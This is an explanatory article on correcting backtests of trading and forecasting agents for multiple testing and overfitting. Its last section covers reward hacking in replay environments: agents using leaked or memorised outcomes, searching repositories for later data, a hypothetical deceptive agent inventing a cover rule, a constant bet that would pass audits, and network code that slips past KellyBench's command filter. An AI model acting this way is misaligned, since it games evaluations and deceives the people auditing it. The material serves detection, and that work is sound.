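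Investors often halve any Sharpe ratio from a backtest. Harvey and Liu argue that this is too lenient for weak strategies and too harsh for strong ones. In their main results, correcting for the number of tests almost always cuts ratios below 0.4 by more than half, and cuts those above 1.0 by at most a quarter. The second figure depends on the setting. In another of their examples, with ten years of monthly returns and 100 tests, a ratio of 0.91 falls to 0.44.

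The size of the haircut also depends on which mistakes the builder wants to avoid. Harvey and Liu take six strategies with p-values of 0.005, 0.009, 0.0128, 0.0135, 0.045 and 0.06. Five pass an ordinary 5% test. Only one passes after the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Two pass under Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five and so on. Both methods limit the probability of even one false discovery to 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg–Yekutieli method instead limits the expected share of false discoveries among the strategies that pass, and four pass under it.

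Harvey and Liu prefer the last method for finance, because an investor with many strategies can tolerate a few bad ones. The same reasoning applies to a builder screening features or ideas for further work. A builder who will deploy a single agent has no other agents to offset a bad choice, and should use one of the stricter methods.

If the builder has kept the daily results of every trial, there is a better option, which needs neither a count of independent trials nor a bell curve. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compares the best of many models with a benchmark, such as holding the market index:

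1. For each trial, subtract the benchmark's result from the trial's result on every day, and average the differences. Record the highest average.
2. Create a new record by resampling blocks of days, as described earlier, with the same days for every trial.
3. Calculate each trial's average on the new record, subtract its average on the real one, and record the highest result. The subtraction removes any real advantage, so what remains is luck.
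4. Repeat 500 or 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these lucky maxima that exceed the real one.

White applied this to 3,654 simple models that each predicted the next day's S&P 500 return from three technical indicators. On 758 days from 1991 to 1994, the best model had a p-value of 0.107 when White treated it as the only one tested, and 0.367 after the correction. A Bonferroni correction would have given a p-value of 1, the maximum, because it ignores how much the models have in common.

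White's Reality Check treats every trial as if it might be as good as the benchmark. A terrible trial with highly variable returns can then produce many of the lucky maxima in step 3, which makes it harder for a good trial to pass. Peter Hansen's 2005 test for superior predictive ability addresses this by dividing each trial's average by its standard error and stopping clearly bad trials from affecting the result. It is the better choice when the search included many poor or erratic agents, as searches over reinforcement learning settings usually do.

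The choice of correction depends mostly on which records are available. The haircut needs only one Sharpe ratio and a rough number of attempts, so a reader can apply it to any paper that gives both. The deflated Sharpe ratio also needs the spread of ratios across trials. White's and Hansen's tests need every trial's daily results, but they work for any score that averages over days or questions, so they suit forecasting agents. For those agents, the builder should resample whole events to keep related questions together. Estimating the probability of backtest overfitting requires the same records, but it evaluates the selection procedure rather than the winner.

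All of these corrections miss some agents with real skill. Harvey and Liu (2020) found that current methods for identifying fund managers who beat the market lacked the power to detect them. If an agent fails a correction, its record is too short to tell skill from luck after so many attempts, and the failure is weak evidence that the agent has no skill.

### What counts as a trial in reinforcement learning

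In reinforcement learning, the number of trials, $N$, is the input that is hard to determine. A trial is any configuration whose score on the evaluation period somebody saw before making the final choice. Suppose a team trains agents with four reward functions, uses five random seeds for each, and saves ten checkpoints (copies of the weights at different stages of training) per run. If it evaluates every checkpoint on 2024 data and keeps the best, it has run $4 \times 5 \times 10 = 200$ trials, even if it describes the work as a comparison of four reward functions.

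The count depends on how the team uses the scores:

- Seeds count if the team keeps the best one. If it decides beforehand to report the average over all five, they do not count.
- Checkpoints count if the team chooses among them by their scores on the evaluation period. Always taking the last one adds nothing.
- Reward variants, prompts, feature sets and trading rules all count, including those the team abandoned after a bad score.
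- Runs that crashed before producing a score do not count.
- Changes to the test itself, such as a different start date or a lower trading fee, count if the team kept the version with the better result.

A separate validation period greatly reduces the number of trials to correct for. If the team makes all 200 comparisons on 2023 data and evaluates only the winner on 2024, the 2024 result is a single trial, provided the team never revises the strategy and tests it on 2024 again. Harvey and Liu describe a researcher who does this after a strategy fails the held-out test. Each round adds a trial that outsiders can't see. On a public benchmark, other teams' published attempts matter too, since a new team usually starts from the methods that scored well.

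The same problem affects forecasting agents, especially when gains are small. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts, all exactly as good as the baseline, on 265 questions, the size of Afifi and colleagues' test set. If the difference in squared error between a prompt and the baseline has a standard deviation of 0.1 on a single question, the average difference has a standard error of $0.1/\sqrt{265} \approx 0.006$. If the prompts' results are independent, the best of the 20 should be about 1.9 standard errors better than average, so it will seem to improve the squared error by about 0.012. That is six times the 0.002 margin of Afifi and colleagues' model.

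### Counting trials that resemble each other

Two checkpoints from the same run may hold almost the same shares every day, so counting them as two independent trials exaggerates the role of luck. If the returns of every pair of trials have the correlation $\rho$, the expected maximum shrinks to

$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\;E[\max{}_N]$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the best of 100 worthless checkpoints has an expected one-year ratio of 0.80 instead of 2.53, which is slightly less than the best of three independent strategies would have. The search through 8,800 trading rules shows the same effect. That many independent rules should have produced a best ratio of about 1.9 on four years of data, but the best one had only 1.27, roughly what 100 independent rules would produce. (This was a single random series, so the figure of 100 is only a rough guide.)

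Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent trials with principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns explain most of the variation in a set of series. The encyclopedia article *Deflated Sharpe ratio* describes another approach, which groups trials with similar returns into clusters and counts each cluster as one trial.

Correlation between trials also reduces the spread $V$ in the deflated ratio, because similar trials have similar scores. In the example with 100 agents, reducing the spread from 0.5 to 0.3 would raise the result from 0.70 to 0.95. A builder who takes the spread from all 100 agents but counts only, say, ten clusters therefore corrects for the correlation twice and makes the winner look too good. The count and the spread should come from the same set, either all the trials or one combined return series per cluster. White's and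 Hansen's tests avoid the problem because they resample the trials together.

### Fitting inside a training run

None of these corrections accounts for overfitting within a training run. The formulas assume that each trial tests a fixed rule on data it was not fitted to. Training adjusts the policy's weights thousands of times to raise its score on the same data, but the whole run is logged as one trial.

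The policy described earlier that fitted 25 groups of random days had a Sharpe ratio of about 4 on its training data. Because it was a single trial, its deflated Sharpe ratio would be above 0.999, even though the asset was unpredictable. Counting a few more trials would not lower it much. A builder would have to try about 18,000 independent fixed rules before the expected best one-year Sharpe ratio reached 4, and there is no principled way to convert a training run into an equivalent number of trials.

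The corrections are therefore valid only for scores on data that training did not use. Harvey and Liu suggest skipping the held-out period and applying a stricter test to the whole record, because splitting the data can eliminate a strategy that works. If a researcher splits 1,000 observations in half, such a strategy may have bad luck in the first half and never be tested on the second. Their suggestion works for a fixed rule with few settings, but not for a neural network trained on the whole record, because no unused data remains to test it on.

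The corrections do not detect leaks either. A leak raises the agent's true Sharpe ratio within the replay, so the deflated Sharpe ratio will correctly show that the result is not due to luck.

### Agents that test ideas without stopping

The methods so far assume that the search ends before anyone counts the trials, but an AI agent that does financial research may never stop searching. It proposes rules, watches them on new data, drops the weak ones and reports a rule when the evidence looks strong enough. Each look at the results gives a rule another chance to pass by luck, and an ordinary 5% test repeated every day will eventually pass almost any rule whose true return is zero.

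Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, propose a procedure called PROMOTE for this situation. It works like a gambler's account. A gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair or unfavourable games, without borrowing, has at most a one in twenty chance of ever having twenty dollars, however long the game goes on. PROMOTE opens such an account for each rule and bets that the rule makes money:

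1. The agent registers a rule by freezing its code, settings and trading costs. A cryptographic fingerprint of the package lets an auditor check later that nobody changed it.
2. The rule receives a share $\pi$ of a fixed budget. The shares of all the rules that the agent ever registers may add up to at most 1.
3. The rule's evidence starts at 1. After each trading day, PROMOTE multiplies it by $1 + \lambda Y$, where $Y$ is the day's return after costs, scaled and capped to lie between −1 and 1, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. In practice it averages five accounts with fixed bets between 2.5% and 35%.
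4. PROMOTE promotes the rule if its evidence ever reaches $1/(\alpha\pi)$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted probability of a false promotion. Trading can start the next day.

If the rule has no edge on any day, the expected value of each factor is at most 1, so the probability of ever reaching the threshold is at most $\alpha\pi$. Adding these bounds over all the rules shows that the probability of any rule without an edge ever reaching its threshold is at most $\alpha$. The guarantee holds even if the rules resemble each other, if the agent checks them every day, and if it chooses new rules by looking at old results.

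This depends on strict record-keeping. Data from before registration can be used to devise a rule but not as evidence for it. If the agent changes a parameter, the changed rule counts as new and needs its own share of the budget. An abandoned rule's share cannot be reused, because the rule has already had a chance to succeed by luck.

Benhamou and colleagues tested PROMOTE with 24 rules, which combine eight calendar patterns, such as buying at the turn of the month, with three groups of funds or industries. Every rule got an equal share, so with $\alpha = 5\%$ the threshold was $24/0.05 = 480$. To create histories without skill, they took 2,868 trading days from January 2015 to May 2026 and randomly reversed the sign of all returns on each day. Across 3,000 such histories, an ordinary 5% test repeated every day promoted at least one worthless rule in 94.5% of cases, while PROMOTE did so in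 none.

PROMOTE takes a long time to detect rules with real skill. When Benhamou and colleagues planted an advantage worth 14.4% a year before costs, PROMOTE detected the rule in 70.1% of histories, after a median of 2,327 trading days, or more than nine years. With an advantage of 9.6% a year it detected the rule in only 7.7% of histories, and with 4.8% in none. Doubling the advantage to 28.8% raised the detection rate to 100%, but detection still took a median of 1,049 days.

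A rough calculation shows why. With the best bet size, the logarithm of the evidence grows each day by about half the square of the daily Sharpe ratio. For $N$ rules with equal shares and an annualised ratio $S$, the wait in years is therefore about

$$\frac{2\ln(N/\alpha)}{S^2}$$

For 24 rules this is about 12 years at a ratio of 1 and 3 years at a ratio of 2. The expression is almost the same as the simple bound on the minimum backtest length, with $N/\alpha$ in place of $N$. The wait again grows slowly with the number of rules, and going from 24 rules to 1,000 lengthens it by only about 60%.

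The test with 24 rules fixed them all in advance, so it did not include an agent that reacts to results. In a second experiment, which simulated 3,000 research programmes, an agent in each programme watched 32 random series and registered those with the best recent record, about ten on average. Repeated ordinary tests produced a false promotion in 93.07% of programmes. Giving each rule its own 5% threshold, without a shared budget, reduced this to 18.4%, and PROMOTE reduced it to 1.77%. The second experiment is more relevant to AI agents, although its random series were much simpler than a market.

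On the real returns from 2015 to 2026, PROMOTE promoted none of the 24 rules. The highest evidence for any rule was 1.93, and the threshold was 480. Repeated ordinary tests would have promoted a January rule in 2016, and that rule lost 0.90% a year over the whole period. The result is little help in estimating how often PROMOTE misses good rules, because only two of the 24 made any money on average, and the better of them earned less than 0.1% a year.

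A promotion also does not guarantee that a rule still works. Evidence accumulates over the rule's whole life, so a rule that made money for five years and then stopped can still cross the threshold. Benhamou and colleagues suggest letting promotions expire and restarting the evidence at 1 for each renewal, with a new share of the budget.

In a historical replay, the guarantee also requires that the agent has no information about the days after registration. Benhamou and colleagues list revised data, stock lists that omit failed companies, and models pretrained on data from the period as possible sources of such information. A language model trained on data about 2020 can register a rule in simulated January 2020 that profits from the crash in March, and PROMOTE will count those profits as new evidence. Registering rules on live markets removes this problem, but the wait then takes years of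 real time.

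## Estimating the probability that the chosen agent is overfitted

Corrections such as the deflated Sharpe ratio test whether the winning configuration's score is too high to be luck. A builder can also test the method used to choose the winner. If the configuration that scores best on one part of the record usually does badly on the rest, the final choice deserves little trust, even if its score is high. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) quantifies this risk as the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO), the chance that the configuration with the best in-sample score ranks below the median of all configurations out of sample.

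### The calculation

The method needs only the results of every trial, so it works equally well for a neural network and for a rule with two settings:

1. Make a table of returns with one row per period and one column per configuration. All columns must cover the same periods.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of consecutive blocks of equal length.
3. Choose half of the blocks as the in-sample half and use the others as the out-of-sample half. Repeat this for every possible choice. With 16 blocks there are $\binom{16}{8} = 12{,}870$ divisions.
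4. In each division, find the configuration with the best in-sample score. The score can be the Sharpe ratio or any other measure that works on part of a record.
5. Rank all $N$ configurations on the out-of-sample half, from 1 for the worst to $N$ for the best. Convert the winner's rank $r$ into a relative rank $\omega$ and its logit $\lambda$:

$$\omega = \frac{r}{N+1}, \qquad \lambda = \ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}$$

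6. The PBO is the share of divisions in which $\lambda \leq 0$.

The logit is zero at the median, negative below it and positive above it. The ranks alone are enough to count the divisions, but a chart of the logits also shows whether the winner usually ends up near the middle or at an extreme.

"In-sample" here refers to the data used to choose among finished agents, not the data used to train them. As with the deflated Sharpe ratio, the returns should come from periods that the agents did not train on, because a policy that has memorised the whole record does well in both halves, which makes the PBO low even though the policy is overfitted.

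For forecasting agents, the rows can be questions in date order, and each entry can be the score of one prompt or checkpoint on that question. Every prompt or checkpoint then has to answer the same questions, and questions about the same event belong in the same block.

### Six divisions by hand

Suppose a builder has tested four trading agents over four quarters, with these returns in percent:

| Quarter | A | B | C | D |
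|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | 6 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Each quarter is one block, and the score is the sum of the returns in a half. Over quarters 1 and 2, A earns 7%, C earns 2%, D loses 3% and B loses 4%, so A wins. Over quarters 3 and 4, A loses 6% and comes last. Its relative rank is $1/5$, and its logit is $\ln(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$. The other five divisions work the same way:

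| In-sample quarters | Winner and its return | Its return in the other half | Its rank there | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A, 7% | −6% | 1 | −1.39 |
| 1 and 3 | C, 3% | 2% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 1 and 4 | A, 4% | −3% | 2 | −0.41 |
| 2 and 3 | B, 7% | −5% | 1 | −1.39 |
| 2 and 4 | C, 2% | 3% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 3 and 4 | B, 6% | −4% | 1 | −1.39 |

The winner falls below the median in four of the six divisions, so the PBO is 67%.

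C earns the most over the whole year, 5%, so the builder would choose C. C was the best agent in one half twice, and both times it was also the best in the other half. The 67% therefore describes the process of picking the best of these four agents on two quarters of data, not the probability that C is overfitted. That process usually picks A or B.

The real choice is based on more data because it uses all four quarters. Bailey and colleagues therefore recommend a record twice as long as the one the builder uses to choose the agent.

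The estimate also depends on which configurations are in the table. If the builder adds four broken agents that lose 10% every quarter, the same agents win each division, but every winner's rank rises by four. The lowest rank is then 5 out of 8, above the median, so the PBO falls from 67% to zero even though A, B, C and D have not changed. If the builder instead leaves out C, the PBO rises to 100%, because a winner exactly at the median counts as overfitted.

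Bailey and colleagues therefore ask researchers to include every configuration they actually tested, and none that was bound to fail. If an optimiser guides the search, they include only the final result of each search, because the early steps are mostly poor. Early checkpoints of a training run are similar, so a sensible compromise is to include only the checkpoints the team might realistically have picked.

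### How to read the number

If no configuration has any skill and their returns are unrelated, the winner's rank in the other half is random, so the PBO averages 50% rather than 100%. The search through 8,800 trading rules on a random price series, described in the previous section, had a PBO of 55%. When Bailey and colleagues planted a real monthly pattern in a similar series, the PBO fell to 13%. The winning rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27 on the random series and 1.54 on the series with the pattern. Those ratios alone would have been weak evidence of which rule had found a real pattern.

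Finding a good strategy this way takes a lot of data. In simulations where 99 configurations had a Sharpe ratio of 0 and one had a Sharpe ratio of 1, the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) was between 70% and 80% with 1,000 days of data, and between 40% and 50% with 2,000 days. When the good configuration had a Sharpe ratio of 2, the PBO was between 10% and 20% with 1,000 days and at most 4% with 2,000. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting anything with a PBO above 5%.

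A low PBO can also be luck, which is easiest to see with only two configurations. Suppose that one leads the other by a total return of $D$ after $T$ days, and that the daily difference between them has a standard deviation of $s$. A random half of the days contains $D/2$ of the lead on average, with a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{T}/2$. The winner changes between the halves if one half contains less than none of the lead or more than all of it. With many short blocks and independent days, this gives

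$$\text{PBO} \approx 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{D}{s\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the ordinary two-sided p-value for the difference between the two configurations. If they are equally good, the PBO is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and it falls below 10% one time in ten. There is no such simple formula for more configurations, but the estimate still depends on the one history that happened.

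The formula also helps explain a criticism in *A Bayesian Approach to Measurement of Backtest Overfitting* (2021). If two configurations perform equally over the whole record, whichever led in one half must have trailed in the other, so the PBO is 100%. But the chance that the leader of one half will trail in a new period is only 50%. The study found this bias in 200 trading rules for the S&P 500 after setting their average returns close to zero. The best rule in one half tended to be the worst in the other. When one rule far outperformed the rest, however, the method was too optimistic.

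On the original returns of these 200 rules, the method gave a PBO of 32%, while a bootstrap gave 44% and the study's preferred Bayesian model gave 40%. The best rule had earned about 21% a year over the 1,000 trading days to May 2013, but its average return over the next 1,000 days was negative.

Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019), in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, object that the divisions overlap heavily. Bailey and colleagues calculate a standard error of less than half a percentage point for 16 blocks by treating the 12,870 divisions as independent observations. But two in-sample halves share half their blocks on average, so the true uncertainty is much larger. Koshiyama and Firoozye add that the method only partly preserves time order. Some divisions use later data to choose an agent and earlier data to test it, as combinatorial splits for training also do.

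### Five cryptocurrency agents

Gort and colleagues applied the method to deep reinforcement learning in 2022, in the cryptocurrency experiment described earlier. They trained and validated the agents on 87 days of five-minute prices from February to April, and tested them on 58 days. For each agent, they randomly drew 50 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the width of the network, from 2,700 possible combinations, which gave them a 92% chance of including at least one of the best 5%.

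They then cut the validation returns into 14 blocks, which can be divided in 3,432 ways, and rejected any agent whose probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) was 10% or more. PPO, TD3 and SAC are widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. The main PPO agent is the one that used combinatorial splits.

| Agent | PBO | Verdict | Return in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary cross-validation | 7.9% | accepted | −55.5% |
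| PPO, combinatorial splits | 8.0% | accepted | −35.0% |
| TD3 | 9.6% | accepted | −59.1% |
| PPO, walk-forward | 17.5% | rejected | −49.4% |
| SAC | 21.3% | rejected | −59.5% |

Gort and colleagues conclude that less overfitted agents earned higher returns. This is true of the main PPO agent, but the estimates order the other agents poorly. The two agents with the lowest PBO differ by only 0.1 percentage points in PBO but by more than 20 percentage points in return. The rejected walk-forward agent did better than two of the three accepted agents. The rank correlation between a low PBO and a high return is 0.5, and a random ordering of five agents would produce a correlation at least that high 22.5% of the time.

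All five agents lost money. Only the main PPO agent lost less than an equal holding of the ten currencies (47.8%), although the walk-forward agent also lost slightly less than a broad cryptocurrency index (50.8%). An estimate based on February to April could not account for the two crashes in the test period. One better result out of five in a single 58-day test is weak evidence that the PBO helps to choose agents.

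The threshold is debatable too. Under the 5% limit that Bailey and colleagues suggest, Gort and colleagues would have rejected all five agents. They describe their own 10% limit as the accepted probability of wrongly calling a sound agent overfitted. But the PBO measures how often a winner falls below the median, so limiting it does not set that error rate.

Gort and colleagues probably got estimates that were too low because of how they built the table. With combinatorial splits, each configuration has ten validation series, each covering two of the five blocks of the training record. They averaged these series position by position. If each series keeps its two blocks in order, the first row of the average combines the opening minutes of blocks 1 to 4, and the row halfway down combines those of blocks 2 to 5. Each row then mixes several dates, and the same days can enter both the in-sample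 and the out-of-sample half. This makes the halves more alike, which helps the in-sample winner keep its rank out of sample. Assembling complete test histories in date order and using one for each configuration would avoid this problem.

### Later uses, and why rank is not profit

In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) had language models search for trading strategies and recorded every strategy they tested, which is valuable because no failed trial can be left out. The searches on US stocks used data from 2017 to 2021 to choose strategies and data from 2022 to 2025 to test them. The search on funds used 2007 to 2016 for selection and 2017 to 2025 for testing.

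| Search | PBO | Sharpe ratio when chosen | Sharpe ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, 100 proposals, US stocks | 1% | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1, variations on one proposal, US stocks | 11% | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 100 proposals, US stocks | 51% | 0.44 | −0.33 |
| GPT-4.1, 39 funds | 80% | 0.37 | −0.23 |

The strategy with a PBO of 1% lost almost all of its advantage. Gencay explains that most of the other candidates were losing money, so the winner could keep its high rank while its own returns faded. Gencay also says that the PBO of 80% correctly predicted that the strategy for funds would fail. But all four strategies failed, including the two with low PBOs, so the table provides no evidence that the PBO can distinguish good searches from bad ones.

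The PBO can also be misleadingly high. If all the configurations are good and perform about equally well, their order changes from one half to the other and the PBO is high, although any of them would be a fine choice. Bailey and colleagues therefore also count how often the winner loses money out-of-sample. In the example with four quarters, this happens in four of the six divisions. In Bailey and colleagues' search through 8,800 rules, the winner's out-of-sample Sharpe ratio was negative in 53% of divisions on the random series and in 13% on the series with the planted pattern. A builder should report this share next to the PBO, since it takes no extra work.

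*Alpha-R1* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to select signals for trading stocks, reports a PBO of 13.3%, 4.9%, 5.7% and 1.6% for four groups of stocks. Its table of returns combines runs of the comparison methods with archived results of Alpha-R1. Low estimates from such a table suggest that the best method usually stayed near the top, but they provide little evidence about versions of Alpha-R1 that its developers may have tried and dropped.

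Sun and Lyuu note that the method applies only to a choice among several strategies, so a team that trains only one agent can't use it.

### Why a leak passes the test

Add a fifth agent, E, to the example with four quarters. A faulty column in its data reveals part of the next quarter's price changes, and E earns 4% every quarter. In any two quarters it earns 8%, while no other agent ever earns more than 7%. E therefore wins all six divisions and also comes first in the other half every time. Its relative rank is always $5/6$, its logit is always $\ln 5 = 1.61$, and the PBO is

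$$\frac{0}{6} = 0$$

Before the builder added E, the PBO was 67%. The leak turned this poor result into a perfect one because it works equally well in every quarter. An agent with a real and steady advantage would produce the same table, so no calculation on these returns can distinguish a leak from a real advantage.

A leak that affects all the agents may not change the estimate. If the faulty column adds 3% a quarter to the returns of A, B, C and D, their ranks stay the same in every half and the PBO remains at 67%. The share of divisions in which the winner loses money falls from four in six to zero, so this second measure makes the contaminated backtest look safer.

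Gencay tested an extreme leak on real prices by giving a strategy the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the selection period and 51.5 in the later test period. Gencay reports that it passed both the deflated Sharpe ratio, with a value of 1.00, and the PBO, for which the paper gives no figure. Bailey and colleagues warn that their method does not check whether a backtest used data unavailable at the time of the decision.

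A language model that remembers the period can also pass this way if its memory covers both halves about equally well. If its knowledge ends partway through the record, its rank may drop in the later blocks and raise the PBO, but comparing scores before and after the cutoff tests for memory directly. The builder should therefore look for leaks before calculating the PBO, and again if one configuration wins nearly every division by a wide margin.

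## How agents exploit a replay environment and how this is detected

A leak that helps an agent equally in every quarter does not show up in the table of returns, so the builder has to read the agent's commands, code, bets and written reasoning, which may reveal it.

### When using a leak is reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that the designer did not intend and that does not achieve the real goal. An agent that earns reward by using later information in a replay is reward hacking, because the designer wants skill that carries over to future events. This can take three quite different forms, which need different checks.

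Training may teach an agent to exploit a leaked signal without any intent to cheat. If a faulty column reveals part of the next day's return, a small trading network that happens to buy when the column is high earns more, and training strengthens that response. The network's log contains only ordinary trades, so the builder has to find the leak in the data, for example with the replacement test.

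A language model may also use an outcome it remembers, and whether that breaks a rule depends on the instructions. Recalling who won an election is allowed if the task was to give the best forecast, but choosing bets because it remembers that they won is a violation if the task was to bet only on the advice of a statistical model. A log of commands doesn't show that the model remembered an outcome, although it may show the effect on the bets.

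An agent may search for later data, as coding agents did in the repository histories of SWE-bench. It may also exploit the simulator's rules, for example by trading at recorded prices with orders so large that they would have moved the price in a real market. Both exploits leave evidence in the agent's commands or orders.

### A football season with a betting account

Grady and colleagues released KellyBench in April 2026. The agent starts the 2023–24 English Premier League season with £220 (scaled to £100,000 in the published results) and goes through 120 matchdays in order. On each matchday it sees the bookmakers' odds from shortly before kick-off. It can bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or a total of more or fewer than 2.5 goals. The environment settles the bets using the real results and gives the agent the day's statistics. The agent also has match data going back to 1993 and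 a sandbox for building prediction models.

The reward for each matchday is the change in the logarithm of the agent's wealth $W$:

$$r_t = \ln\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}$$

Over a season, these rewards add up to the logarithm of final wealth divided by initial wealth. Losing half the account costs as much reward as doubling it earns, so reckless bets don't pay. The best share of the account to stake on a single bet is given by the Kelly criterion, after which the benchmark is named:

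$$f = \frac{bp-(1-p)}{b}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of winning and $b$ is the profit per pound staked. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 built a model that gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City in the opening match. The odds offered a profit of £7 per pound, which implies a 12.5% chance. With $p=0.401$ and $b=7$, the formula gives 0.315. The agent staked a quarter of that share, £17, on Burnley and £11 on a draw and a low score. City won 3–0, and the agent lost all three bets.

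Grady and colleagues ran five models five times each. Every model lost money on average.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% made the task harder. A person with two years' experience of football models and a week to prepare made 5.1% on 39 bets. Such a set of bets would lose money 38% of the time, according to that person's own probabilities.

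Seven of the 25 runs had label leakage in the agent's own backtest or prediction code, meaning that outcomes the model was supposed to predict were used in its inputs or fitting. In the best Opus run, the agent's backtest showed a return of 9,858% because a calibration step had used the full training set. The run itself returned 21.5%, which Grady and colleagues attribute to cautious stakes.

A leaky backtest misleads the agent about its own skill, and under the Kelly formula an inflated probability directly increases the stake. This leakage is not reward hacking, because it earns the agent nothing. KellyBench pays only for bets on matches whose results the agent has not yet received.

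### Three leak routes and the defences against them

Grady and colleagues list three sources of later information that the agent itself could use: memorized individual results, memorized facts about the season as a whole (such as which team won the league), and results found on the internet.

KellyBench blocks network access to stop agents from looking up outcomes online. Its command tool rejects common network commands, and an agent that makes three attempts is disqualified and loses its account. A builder who copies this should also cut the connection itself, because an agent can write network code that a filter on command text does not recognise.

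To guard against memory, Grady and colleagues instruct agents in the prompt to follow a rules-based strategy and not bet on intuition, and threaten to ban them from betting and take their money if they don't. The researchers read the agents' trajectories (the full records of their reasoning, commands and bets) and conclude that the agents complied. They advise others who run the benchmark to audit trajectories too, and to disqualify agents that ignore the instruction.

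One trajectory shows how much depends on compliance. Before the opening match, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew City had won 3–0, which suggested backing City and a high score. It then wrote "I must base my decisions on a reliable model" and followed its statistical model. Staking the whole account on more than 2.5 goals, at odds of 1.67, would have earned 67% in a day. The Kelly formula gives this same stake when the outcome is certain, since $f=1$ when $p=1$.

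A deceptive agent could have looked for a statistical rule that happened to favour City and given that rule as its reason. Grady and colleagues argue that such an agent would have to keep changing its rule to fit the results it remembered. They saw no such changes, and most agents hardly adapted their strategies.

Memory of the season as a whole is harder to catch, because an agent can exploit it with a single rule applied all year. The 2023–24 season averaged 3.28 goals per match, compared with a historical average of 2.67, and had 82 draws instead of the usual 97. Football models typically raise the probability of a draw to match the draw rate in past seasons. An agent could use its memory that this season was high-scoring to leave out that adjustment and bet against draws.

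Grady and colleagues think this would take an extremely high degree of hidden reasoning, but a much simpler hack exists. If goals follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events, an average of 2.67 gives a 50% chance of more than 2.5 goals in a match. With an average of 3.28 it is 64%. A bookmaker who priced the bet at 50% and added a 5.3% margin would offer odds of about 1.90, and always betting on more than 2.5 goals would then earn

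$$0.64 \times 1.90 - 1 \approx 21\%$$

per pound staked. Bookmakers price each match separately and adjust during the season, so the real gain would be smaller. Still, "always bet on many goals" is a rules-based strategy, never changes, and would pass an audit that looks for bets based on intuition.

### Whether poor scores rule out the use of memory

Grady and colleagues argue that the agents made no effective use of memory, because they lost money and their strategies were unsophisticated. On a 52-point scale drawn up with professional bettors, the best model scored 26.5%, compared with 73.1% for the human with experience of football models.

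The losses rule out heavy use of remembered results. Betting 5% of the account at odds of 2.0 on each of ten remembered results would multiply the account by $1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$, and no model's average is close to that. The models' probabilities were also less accurate than the odds on the bets they placed, whereas an agent that chose its bets from memory would probably have been more accurate than the odds on those bets.

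A losing run does not rule out occasional use of memory. Two bets on remembered results add about 10%, so a run that ended down 7.9% could have lost 16.5% without them. Poor execution can also hide an attempt to use memory. In 13 of the 25 runs, the agent failed to use the betting tools correctly, and an agent that can't place a bet can't profit from knowing the result. The lack of sophistication is even weaker evidence that agents didn't use memory, because betting on a remembered winner takes no skill.

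A profit would not prove that the model remembered the season either. Grady and colleagues simulated many seasons by resampling the daily returns of Claude Opus 4.6's runs, and about a third ended in profit. A comparison with a season that the model cannot know would settle the question, ideally with a control model as well, as in the memory tests described earlier.

The argument also applies only to models that have not trained in the environment. KellyBench has three training seasons, 2000–01, 2010–11 and 2020–21, and a model trained on them would earn more reward whenever it used its memory of the results. The argument stops working once a model scores well, which is when a builder most needs to know whether the score is real. Grady and colleagues plan to introduce a live version at that point. There seem to be no published results yet from a live version or from newer models, so the evidence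 covers only models from early 2026.

### Orders that never move the price

An agent can exploit a replay without knowing anything about the future, because the recorded market does not react to the agent's bets. In KellyBench, an agent may stake its whole account on one match without changing the odds. If it won 20 such bets in a row at odds of 1.8, £100,000 would become £12.7 billion, a sum no bookmaker would have paid. William Benter, who ran a large computer-based betting operation on Hong Kong horse races, limited his stakes partly because his own bets moved the odds.

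The same flaw in a trading environment can teach an agent to place orders that would lose money in reality. Suppose the agent has found a real signal worth 0.1% of the amount it buys, and that each additional \$100,000 in an order raises the average purchase price by 0.1%. For an order of $q$ dollars, the replay pays $0.001\,q$, while the real profit is

$$0.001\,q - 10^{-8}q^2$$

| Order | Profit in the replay | Profit if the price reacts |
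|---|---|---|
| \$50,000 | \$50 | \$25 |
| \$100,000 | \$100 | \$0 |
| \$1,000,000 | \$1,000 | −\$9,000 |

The best real order is \$50,000, but in the replay a larger order always earns more, so training pushes the agent towards the largest order the environment allows. Testing on later dates does not reveal the problem, because the simulator applies the same rule to those dates.

A simple check is to run the frozen agent with ten times the starting capital. If its percentage return stays the same despite the larger orders, the simulator probably ignores their effect on prices. The builder can then cap each order at a small share of the recorded trading volume, or make costs rise with order size, and see how much of the return remains.

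*Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026), an audit of 91 papers on trading with language models, found that half of the trading tests deduct no costs. In such a test, an agent can trade on tiny price movements with no penalty for trading often.

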